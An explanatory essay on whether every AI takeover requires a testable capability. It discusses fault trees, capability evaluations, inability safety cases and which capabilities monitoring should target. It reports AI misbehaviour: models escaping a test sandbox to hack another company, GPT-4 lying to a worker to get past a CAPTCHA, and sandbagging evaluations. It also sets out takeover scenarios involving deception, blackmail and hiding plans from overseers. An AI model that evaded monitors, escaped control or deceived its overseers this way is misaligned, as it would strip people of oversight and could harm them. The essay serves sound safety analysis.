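# Does every AI takeover scenario require a capability that could be monitored?

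## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain decisive, lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened, but AI companies and governments plan for the possibility. Much of their planning relies on the assumption that an AI system could not take over, or cause a catastrophe of similar size, without first acquiring some recognisable capability, such as skill at hacking, persuasion, weapons development or AI research. If so, developers who test each new model for those capabilities will get a warning. Otherwise, a model could pass every test and still play a central part in a catastrophe.

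Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which explains how the company handles severe risks from its models, contains a short version of the assumption. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then defines its thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. Most of the dispute is about whether the paths can be foreseen and whether the capabilities are necessary.

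### Outcomes and conditions

The phrase "a catastrophe of similar size" needs a scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counts a risk as extreme if it would kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or badly disrupt the social and political order, for instance through a war between states.

Policy documents speak more often of "loss of control" than of takeover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. This is broader than takeover because, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025),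 in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, plotted twelve concrete loss-of-control scenarios by how severe and how persistent the harm would be. Eight fell in a middle band, where the damage would be great but people could still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Only four reached the top category, permanent harm on the scale of human extinction. Findings about loss-of-control scenarios in general therefore mostly concern less severe events.

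In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, culture and government, without any AI seizing control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path in which employers widely adopt generally capable AI because it is useful. The AI displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy and, in the worst case, can't afford the basics of survival. Shevlane and colleagues left "structural" risks, which depend especially heavily on social, political and economic forces, out of their plan for testing models because they judged that testing a model reveals less about such risks.

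Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so.

Capability here means what a system can do when it tries. Stix and colleagues use the word for what a system can do under ideal conditions, where testers have drawn out the ability as well as they can and supplied enough resources. Propensity is what the system tends to do in ordinary use. The deployment environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a bank, for example) and the tools, permissions, resources and authority people have given the AI. An AI with access to cloud computing may be able to start up new machines or copy out its own weights, the numbers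 that make up a trained model. A customer-service chatbot doesn't have that access, however capable its underlying model is.

All three conditions were present, on a small scale, in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had the skill to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, they were inclined to cheat, and the supposedly sealed environment had a route to the internet.

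A scenario of this kind needs all three conditions, so removing any one would in principle prevent it. Testers concentrate on capability because a system that cannot cause the harm is safe whatever its inclinations. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its goals have gone wrong.

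### What a capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable large-scale harm. For example, to test whether a chatbot could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus, testers recruit people with no expertise, give some of them the model and leave the others with only the internet, and compare the laboratory protocols they write for recovering a virus. In one such study that CSIS describes, people with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. A trial using models from mid-2025 had 153 participants do the work in a laboratory, and found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages.

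The two results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are separate steps on the same path, and a model can help a great deal with the first without making the second any easier. CSIS accordingly counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." In tests for takeover risk, the model takes the novice's place. Testers give it a computer, some tools and a goal, and see how far it gets.

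So a test score is a warning only when combined with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by describing capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on the people who use the system, the defences they meet and the setting. The claim that every takeover requires a capability that could be monitored is therefore a claim about all threat models for takeover.

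### Stopping an attack at a step it cannot skip

Engineers have used fault trees to reason about necessary steps since 1962, when, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Laboratories developed the method to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards, asking at each stage which immediate causes would be enough to produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins alternatives.

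*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), uses a fault tree with three components. The system fails if A fails and either B or C also fails. The smallest combinations of faults that bring the system down, called minimal cut sets, are {A, B} and {A, C}. The same tree also gives the smallest groups of faults that someone would have to prevent to keep the system running. These are {A}, since A is in both combinations, and {B, C}. The manual calls these groups minimal path sets but suggests "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name.

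Computer security took up a related idea from the military, whose targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" running from finding a target to assessing the damage. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven phases: researching the target, building the malicious file, delivering it, triggering it, installing a back door, opening a channel to the attacker's servers, and finally stealing or damaging something. The intruder has to complete all seven, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. In the paper's worked example, an attacker returns after three months with a new delivery route and gets past the defences that worked the first time. The second attempt still fails because the attacker has reused an exploit that the defenders now know.

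That example also shows that the method needs a record of past attacks. Lockheed Martin's response team had years of real intrusions to study, and its attackers repeated themselves because changing every step is expensive, but no such record exists for AI takeovers. Jackson and colleagues object more broadly to borrowing from nuclear and aerospace safety, where analysts can mostly specify how a system might fail before it does. They doubt that this holds for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

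A kill chain also differs from the claim in scope, because it describes one kind of attack, while a claim about *every* takeover has to hold for all the chains. Breaking one chain stops only that kind of attack. An employee who already has a password, for example, can skip delivery and exploitation, and monitoring software will register much of their activity as normal use.

### Chokepoints and covering sets

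When applied to AI, the claim conflates four questions. Do all scenarios involve the same capability, or could each involve a different one? Is the capability necessary, or only useful? Could anyone name it in advance? Could anyone observe it early enough to act?

Only the question about "one" or "some" is purely logical, and we can settle its meaning with a little set theory. Let S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ be the scenarios, each written as the set of steps it needs, so that a scenario fails if any of its steps is missing.

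- A **chokepoint** is a step that belongs to every one of these sets, that is, a member of S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.
- A **covering set** is a group of steps H that shares at least one member with every scenario: H ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅ for each i. (Mathematicians call it a hitting set.)

A chokepoint is therefore a covering set with one member. In the NASA example, A is a chokepoint. B and C together form a covering set, but neither is a chokepoint.

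The claim that takeover requires dangerous capabilities can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the same dangerous capability is a step in every takeover scenario. On the weak reading, every scenario includes at least one dangerous capability, but it may be a different one each time. People arguing about the claim can easily shift from one reading to the other, and the weak reading is much easier to defend.

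A toy case with three scenarios shows how the readings come apart:

- S₁ = {automated AI research, hacking}
- S₂ = {automated AI research, persuasion}
- S₃ = {ordinary competence, granted authority}

Automated AI research means AI systems building better AI systems, or greatly speeding up that work. In S₁ and S₂, a system uses it to become much more capable, then either breaks in to get what it needs or persuades people to hand it over. In S₃, the system is merely good at its job, and people give it more and more control until it holds decisive power.

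No step appears in all three sets, so there is no chokepoint, but monitoring two steps is enough to cover all three scenarios. One step must come from S₃, and the other must cover both S₁ and S₂, which share only automated AI research. The possible pairs are therefore automated AI research with either ordinary competence or granted authority. Neither of these last two is a dangerous capability, since ordinary competence is what customers pay for and granted authority is a fact about what people have done with the system. A laboratory that tested perfectly for automated research, hacking and persuasion would detect S₁ and S₂ in advance but miss S₃.

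Both readings fail only because of S₃. Without it, the strong reading would be true, since every remaining scenario requires automated AI research. A defender of the claim could reply that S₃ as written leaves something out. Perhaps an AI with a great deal of authority would still have to deceive its overseers to keep that authority once they grew worried. If so, S₃ requires deception, which is on most lists of dangerous capabilities, and the weak reading survives. To rebut this, an opponent has to describe a version of S₃ in which the AI takes over without such deception.

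Under the formal version, two scenarios that share no dangerous capability are enough to refute the strong reading, and one scenario that contains none refutes the weak reading. The claim is harder to confirm, because adding a scenario to the list can eliminate a chokepoint or open a gap in a covering set but can never do the reverse. A survey of published scenarios can therefore refute the claim if it contains a realistic counterexample, but it can support the claim only as far as the list is complete. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn engineers that fault trees have the same limit, because a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judged realistic.

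The answer can also depend on wording, because defining a step broadly enough creates a chokepoint. If hacking and persuasion both count as "acquiring resources against human wishes", S₁ and S₂ share that step as well. Any covering set becomes a chokepoint if its members are combined into a single step called "at least one of these". Whether takeover has a chokepoint therefore depends partly on which steps are specific enough to build a test around.

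### Necessary, nameable and visible in time

A step can be necessary within a scenario without being necessary for takeover. S₁ fails without hacking, but S₂ remains possible. Many other capabilities are worth monitoring because they make many paths faster or more likely to succeed. But a model that lacks them might still have another path, so their absence is not enough to show that it could not take over even if it tried, which is what a developer needs to argue.

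The capabilities a system needs also depend on its access. It needs to be good at hacking to break into a data centre, but not if its owner has given it the administrator's password. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, hired crowdworkers or another AI system can sometimes supply a specific capability that the model lacks. The step requiring that capability still takes place, but a test of the model alone would not find the capability.

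To be useful, the claim must also name the capability in advance. Every takeover could require some particular capability without anyone knowing which one, and the claim would then be true but help nobody. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require, though they give a broad list of candidates. Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what each one consists of, and how much of it would be too much. For example, many researchers worry about AI systems that spread and sustain themselves without human help, but they dispute whether such a system would strictly need to be able to copy itself. Stix and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot yet act on a framework built on capabilities and propensities, and they propose limiting where AI systems run, what they can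 reach and what they have permission to do.

The disagreement about amounts also exposes a simplification in the set-theoretic version, which treats a step as either in a set or not, just as a fault tree treats a component as either failed or not. Stamatelatos and colleagues admit that a valve that opens partway is awkward to model this way. Nearly all capabilities come in degrees too. Someone has to choose the level at which a system counts as able to hack before hacking can be a member of a set, and that threshold will miss any scenario that works at a lower level.

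Monitoring must also detect a step early enough for people to respond. Suppose testers would detect step x on date D, the scenario containing x becomes irreversible on date T, and people need a period r to respond. Monitoring x protects against that scenario only if the lead time, T − D, is greater than r. If every member of a covering set is detected too late, monitoring the set gives no protection. Hutchins and colleagues built their approach around this problem. They urged defenders to move detection towards the start of the chain, because a defender who catches an intruder at one phase can assume that all the earlier phases have succeeded. In AI, the start may be hard to locate. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as potentially a "creeping problem", in which it is difficult to say when control was lost, especially beforehand. A timely test can also give the wrong result because,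 as Bengio and colleagues note, models have become better at telling a test from real use.

### Why "enough intelligence" does not count

One version of the claim is true beyond serious dispute, because every takeover needs an AI intelligent enough to take over. In the notation above, this means adding "sufficient general ability" to every scenario's set.

This chokepoint is useless to a monitor. Developers are trying to increase general ability, so an alarm tied to it would go off with each better model, including all the harmless ones, and people would soon ignore it. Apparently for this reason, Shevlane and colleagues left browsing the internet and understanding text off their list of dangerous capabilities as generically useful, though they concede that both could matter to nearly any harmful plan. A high enough score on some general measure might still serve as a trigger for closer inspection,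 but testers would know only when to look harder, not what to look for, and the claim implies that there is something in particular to find.

The statement that every takeover needs the ability to carry out a takeover is at the opposite extreme. It is specific and true by definition, but the first convincing demonstration of that ability could well be the takeover itself. A step worth testing must fall between these extremes. It must be narrow enough that ordinary progress does not count as reaching it, and early enough that people can still act once they detect it.

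By that standard, the only usable covering pair in the toy case is {automated AI research, granted authority}. The other pair, {automated AI research, ordinary competence}, also covers all three scenarios, but models have been competent at ordinary work for some time, so an alarm for it would already have gone off. Testers can test whether a model can automate AI research, but to find out how much authority people have granted it, someone would have to review the permissions and contracts of the organisations that use it.

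## The case that every takeover needs a testable capability

The case for relying on capability tests starts from how little an AI system has of its own. Governments control the weapons, banks and investors hold most of the money, companies own the factories and data centres, and people run the institutions that decide who may use them. An AI system has only what people have given it. To take over, it would have to get hold of much of the rest while people tried to stop it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

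1. People hold the weapons, money, machines and institutions on which power depends.
2. An AI system can gain control of these against human wishes only by hacking into them, persuading or deceiving the people in charge, building its own equivalents, or out-planning its opponents.
3. Each of these is a skill.
4. Testers can measure skills.
5. A model that fails an easier task on which the real one depends will fail the real one too.

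The inability argument is that, if all five are true, a model that fails the right tests could not take over even if it tried.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says that warnings about human extinction from AI are mostly vague about how systems would get from their current abilities to posing such a threat. The second premise outlines an answer. Someone who wants what another person holds can take it, get the holder to give it up, or make a substitute, and each of these requires a recognisable kind of skill. Anyone who thinks an AI could take over by some other means has to describe those means.

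Skills are easier to test than intentions because a skill produces results whenever someone uses it. For example, testers can check whether an exploit gives access to the target computer. A harmful intention might affect behavior only once, in circumstances that no tester thought to create.

### What a failed test proves

Under the fifth premise, testers can learn about catastrophic tasks without running them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, explains the reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). His "tripwires" are capabilities dangerous enough that a developer should commit in advance to strong safeguards, and to delaying a model if the safeguards aren't ready. He pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of it that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through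 a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers look for cheaper tests that a model would have to pass on the way. Let C mean that a model has the dangerous capability, L that it would pass the limit eval, and P that it would pass a cheaper test. The argument assumes that

C ⇒ L ⇒ P, and therefore not-P ⇒ not-C.

For example, a model that can't answer written questions about growing a pathogen can't coach a novice through growing one. If a model fails those questions, evaluators can skip months of laboratory work.

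Passing a test doesn't prove that a model has the capability. A model may answer every question correctly and still be a poor coach, so a developer whose model passes the simpler test still needs to run a harder one. Even a model that passes the limit eval might lack the real capability, because a controlled test is easier than real-world conditions. But no practical test would then be left to settle the question, and Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

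A model's failure on a test is informative only if the model did as well as it could. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. Anyone who tested it before then could have recorded failures on tasks it was capable of doing. The easy-to-run test also has to measure a true prerequisite. If a model could reach the same result without doing the tested task, failing that task doesn't show that the model can't reach the result.

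### Why the argument can ignore motives

A developer who uses the inability argument doesn't have to know what a model is inclined to do. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show why with a simple formula. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm, and scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming is

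P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes).

The model's motives affect the middle factor. Balesni and colleagues describe two versions of the inability argument, which address the other two factors. "Scheming inability" shows that the first factor is small because the model lacks the reasoning or self-knowledge to scheme. "Harm inability" shows that the third factor is small because the model couldn't cause the outcome even if nobody tried to prevent it.

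Suppose that tests justified putting the first factor at 1% or less. The whole product would then be at most 1%, even if the model were certain to scheme given the ability and certain to succeed. (The figure is only an illustration. Balesni and colleagues expect any actual numbers to be badly calibrated and use the formula to organise the reasoning.)

This matters because good evidence about motives is hard to get. Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, is too immature to support a safety case. Shevlane and colleagues explain that testers would need confidence that a model behaves well across a very wide range of settings, and that a chatbot's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent shutdown.

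But the inability argument gets weaker as models improve. When a model starts passing the simple tests, its developer needs harder ones, and when it passes those, the argument no longer holds. The developer then has to show that outside controls would prevent a takeover or that the model would not attempt one.

### What the lists contain

To use the argument, testers need a list of capabilities to test. Shevlane and colleagues published the best-known early list in 2023, with nine entries. Most are offensive, meaning that they help a system exert influence or threaten security. *Cyber-offence*, for instance, covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and slipping subtle bugs into code for later use. A few entries would mainly help a system escape oversight. *Situational awareness* means that a model knows it is a model, can tell training and testing from real use, and knows facts such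 as which company trained it and who has administrative access. *Self-proliferation* means that it could break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run further AI systems on them.

Karnofsky's list is shorter because he had a narrower purpose. A tripwire has to meet five criteria:

- It is connected to a plausible account of how the harm would come about.
- Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by a foreign state.
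- The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion, or both.
- Its description is concrete enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- It might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky lists six capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: coaching a non-expert through making a basic one, and raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of a top team. Two concern hacking: raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software vulnerabilities. The other two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective and automating AI research. Karnofsky calls the list a sketch that further analysis might overturn. He is married to the president of the AI company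 Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in it and in OpenAI.

In 2026, the experts who named capability, propensity and opportunity as the conditions for active loss of control published a list of seven relevant capabilities. They present it as only a selection, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough for active loss of control. The list has little in common with Karnofsky's.

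| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | Karnofsky | 2026 loss-of-control list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes (two entries) | No |
| Weapons | Yes | Yes (two entries) | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long-term planning and autonomous action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Situational awareness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying and sustaining itself | Yes | No | Yes |
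| Evading oversight | Under self-proliferation | No | Yes |
| Inferring what people think | Partly, under political strategy | No | Yes |
| Political strategy | Yes | No | No |

Karnofsky focuses on what an AI could do to the world, though he mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible additions. The 2026 list mostly covers how an AI could escape the people supervising it. Shevlane and colleagues cover both topics.

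Persuasion is the only capability with its own entry on all three lists, but that doesn't show that every takeover requires it. A capability can be listed because it is dangerous in some scenarios, and nobody compiling these lists set out to show that any one capability is part of every scenario. At most, each list is a proposed covering set, meaning that every scenario requires at least one capability on it. Karnofsky left out capabilities that seemed far off or too vague to test, and a covering set might need some of them. If a model crossed none of his six tripwires, that would be reassuring about six kinds of catastrophe, but he doesn't claim that the model would be unable to take over.

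### Two attempts to say what is necessary

A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, came closer to claiming that a testable capability is necessary. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

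The team examined three routes to human extinction. It concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. It found disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The third route was to heat the planet. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, would make the Earth uninhabitable.

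The RAND report is cautious about the last two routes. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It calls deliberate heating a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

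Across the three routes, the team found four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. In fault-tree terms, each is therefore a chokepoint for extinction, which is a much stronger claim than anyone makes for the entries on the longer lists.

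Only the third, however, is clearly a capability that a laboratory could test in a model. The first is a propensity. The second may come from skill at hacking, but people could also grant it, and one of the nuclear scenarios begins with a government deliberately putting AI into its chain of decision. The fourth depends largely on whether the world has enough capable robots to run power stations and repair data centres. Someone could monitor that by counting robots rather than testing models, and it might give years of warning.

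The study also focuses on extinction, which requires more than takeover does. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, raised this objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. When German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of nine million surrendered after losing about 0.01% of its population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could keep people alive to maintain its machines, so it wouldn't need to meet the fourth requirement or have the objective of causing extinction. The Observatory also sees no reason why a very capable AI would keep to the three routes RAND chose. It agrees with RAND's decision to study capability first, because an AI able to take control is dangerous whether the harmful goal comes from the system or from a person directing it.

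Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had studied takeover itself a year earlier. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), he took six capabilities, based on a list that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, and compared them with the language models of the time. The six are amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and being economically productive. A seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, enters separately. Baum writes the risk as

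R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇),

where P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, given the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that it does so with catastrophic results. As in the formula for scheming, a low enough value for ability makes the risk low whatever the goals.

Baum found that models showed some ability in all six areas but fell far short in most. They did badly at strategising, which he considered arguably the most important. GPT-4, for example, struggled to write a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. In hacking, he found that models served as tools for human operators and did not mount their own operations. He concluded that there was a low, perhaps very low, chance that a model of that generation could take over.

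These findings are out of date, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out the attack without a human operator directing it, the step Baum thought was missing. His method has held up better. GCRI's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, the institute's summary, recommends monitoring AI systems for signs that they are acquiring these characteristics, and taking more aggressive measures if they do. But Baum cautioned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover, so if a system falls short on one of them, the estimated risk is lower but takeover can't be ruled out.

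### Watching for automated AI research

Testing a long list of capabilities is expensive, and the list may still leave something out. Some people therefore propose monitoring one capability that would lead to the others. Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if language models were doing most of the leading research on language models, and Karnofsky gives the fullest argument for treating automated AI research as that one capability.

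His first reason is that a model able to do AI research could lead to other dangerous capabilities. The leading AI research teams of 2024 probably had no more than a few hundred people each. Because a company can run many copies of a model at once, one that could do those people's work might be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. The copies would improve AI, the improved AI would do better research, and systems could soon far surpass people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Someone who monitored only those skills might see them all appear at once.

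Karnofsky's second reason holds even if no such feedback loop starts. He expects AI systems to become good at AI research before research in other fields, because developers are training them for it, experiments give quick results, and little of the work requires a physical body. Skill at AI research would also indicate general skill at long, unpredictable projects. He used it as a proxy and left out separate tripwires for fields such as robotics and surveillance.

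Automating research also carries a more direct risk. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates the dangers of handing over the research process from those of the rapid progress that may follow. Balesni and colleagues give examples of the first kind. An AI working inside its developer's company could tamper with its successor's training data, or produce safety research with subtle but serious flaws.

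A model crosses Karnofsky's tripwire if it can do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if AI, by any mechanism, dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024. The second condition covers an AI that speeds up research without working as a human researcher does. Developers can check for this speedup by tracking how quickly their models improve.

Automated research is a chokepoint only if human researchers would not produce a system capable of takeover on their own. If they could do so more slowly, some takeover scenarios don't involve automated research. Defenders can reasonably answer that slower progress leaves more time for other tests to work, but then they still need those tests.

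The second difficulty is lead time. The faster automated research would produce the other capabilities, the stronger the case for monitoring it, but the less time people would have to respond after detecting it. If dangerous levels of hacking and persuasion would follow full automation within weeks, and a response takes months, an alarm at full automation comes too late. Karnofsky therefore wants preparations for a wide range of risks, including some that seemed speculative in 2024, to be complete before a model crosses the tripwire. In practice, the alarm has to go off at partial automation, and someone has to decide how much automation should trigger it.

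### Watching for stealth

The other, stronger version of the argument starts from the people who would resist a takeover. They can switch off servers, withdraw permissions and retrain a model. An AI that showed its intentions early would give them reason to do so, so a takeover plan would have to stay hidden until they could no longer stop it. Balesni and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goals conflict with the interests of the company it works in. If it can't hide those goals, the company can easily notice and correct the problem.

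Besides being able to lie, a system that hides a plan has to know that it is an AI under supervision, work out when people are watching, and behave well at those times while still making progress on the plan. Each part depends on situational awareness and on reasoning that supervisors don't see or don't understand. A model without these abilities could not carry out a covert takeover, however good it was at hacking. This is the scheming inability argument again, used here to propose what to monitor. Balesni and colleagues add that a system that could reason only in readable language would be much easier to catch, since supervisors could look for the plan in its written reasoning.

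Another reason to prioritize stealth is that the results of every other test depend on whether the model can hide its abilities. Balesni and colleagues describe an AI with very strong hacking abilities that deliberately does badly in an evaluation so that its developer classes it as a medium risk. Evidence that a model can't scheme is also evidence that its failures in other tests are real. A tester would therefore want to establish that the model can't scheme before relying on the other results.

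A model that is good enough at hiding its abilities could hide this one too. Defenders of the argument can reply that the skill is unlikely to appear fully formed, so earlier models would attempt it clumsily and testers would catch some of them. The first signs of situational awareness, a prerequisite for scheming, would then be the most useful warning, and models already often recognise when they are being tested. Developers who want to keep using the argument therefore have to show that models still fall short in some other part of scheming, such as planning over long periods without leaving a trace.

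Even a perfect test for stealth would cover only covert takeovers. An AI might act openly if it could move faster than people could respond, or if it had already gained enough force to make resistance seem pointless, as in Rotterdam. Defenders of the claim that every takeover needs a testable capability would say that an AI could hardly reach such a position without a covert phase. That is plausible where people are watching for trouble, but less so where they have gladly let the system expand.

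### When someone else supplies the missing skill

Under the fifth premise, if a model fails at one step, the whole plan would fail. That inference is valid only if the model has to perform the step itself, and this weakness affects every list. Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous scenarios to combine several capabilities, but they concede that the model need not supply all of them itself.

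Suppose a plan needs three skills, a, b and c. One model has only a, another has only b, and a human accomplice has only c. Each would fail a test of the full plan and of at least two of its steps, but together they have all three skills. Whether the plan is feasible depends on the combined abilities of everyone and everything a system can call on, and those can grow after testing ends. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the tools a model might use include other models that do not exist yet.

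In a small example from testing before its release in 2023, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It asked a human worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker wondered whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. A test of puzzle-solving alone would have shown that GPT-4 could not get past the CAPTCHA, but it made up for the missing skill with a few minutes of the worker's help.

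Defenders can reply that the model in this case had to deceive someone to borrow a skill, and deception is on the lists. An AI that wanted to hire people on a large scale would also need money, which the Existential Risk Observatory suggests it might get by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Borrowing one dangerous capability would then require another, and a monitor could watch for the skills needed to recruit and pay helpers. Coordinating capabilities is also a demanding skill, since, according to the 2026 list, an AI would have to use several together, in sequence, over long periods and in real conditions.

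Another part of the reply is to test models in combination with tools, other models and people. Shevlane and colleagues recommend evaluating models both alone and as part of larger systems that include tools and other models. For five of Karnofsky's six tripwires, the proposed limit evals already pair the model with people. With its help, novices try a laboratory task, professional hackers attack consenting organisations, and experts in persuasion try to change votes for less than the usual cost. Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent, in which an American nuclear weapons laboratory asked physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a bomb without access to classified information. Tests of this kind measure what the model and its human partners can do together, including any skills the people supply. They can't include every possible partner, but they remove the assumption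 that the model works alone.

The defenders have more trouble with cases in which people hand over power itself, without being deceived or pressured. The second premise covers only ways of gaining resources *against* human wishes, and people who give power willingly are not acting against their wishes at the time. Even if the AI later had to deceive its overseers to keep that power, keeping it may take much less skill than winning it. In one of Baum's scenarios, people gradually let language models run industry, infrastructure and the military because the results are good, until they can no longer remove the automation without widespread breakdown and suffering. By then, the models would not have to hack or deceive anyone to stay in place.

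## The case that no particular capability is needed

The inability argument works only if a takeover would require a skill that testers know to look for, at a level they would recognise as dangerous. Its critics doubt this for different reasons. Karnofsky has argued that AIs with only human-level abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, expect a takeover to involve extraordinary ability, but they think nobody can predict how the AI would use it. The researcher Kaj Sotala points out that an AI with many possible routes to power needs only one of them to work.

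### Numbers in place of brilliance

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems might turn on people and asks what would happen if they did so together. He assumes only an AI that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas Bostrom had imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan and out-invent everyone.

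His argument depends on how much more it costs to train an AI than to run it. Adapting estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that went into training could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years,

of work. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. If the training run lasted only four months, the same machines could run about 900 million copies at once. Even the lower figure is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

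Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a smaller estimate for a nearer date. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects that the cluster used to train a very capable model, at the size projected for about 2027, could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, though Amodei notes that the copies might have to wait for the physical world or slower software to respond.

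Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI copies could win without any brilliant members. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid engineer, scientist or trader, and together they might build an economy as large as the human one. He asks readers to imagine a planet with as many skilled people as Earth, all trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The AIs' main problem would be avoiding being shut down. Karnofsky concedes that if their plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might recruit people to rent it for them by deceiving them, blackmailing them or sincerely promising to treat them well later. They might also falsify a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing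 the company's work.

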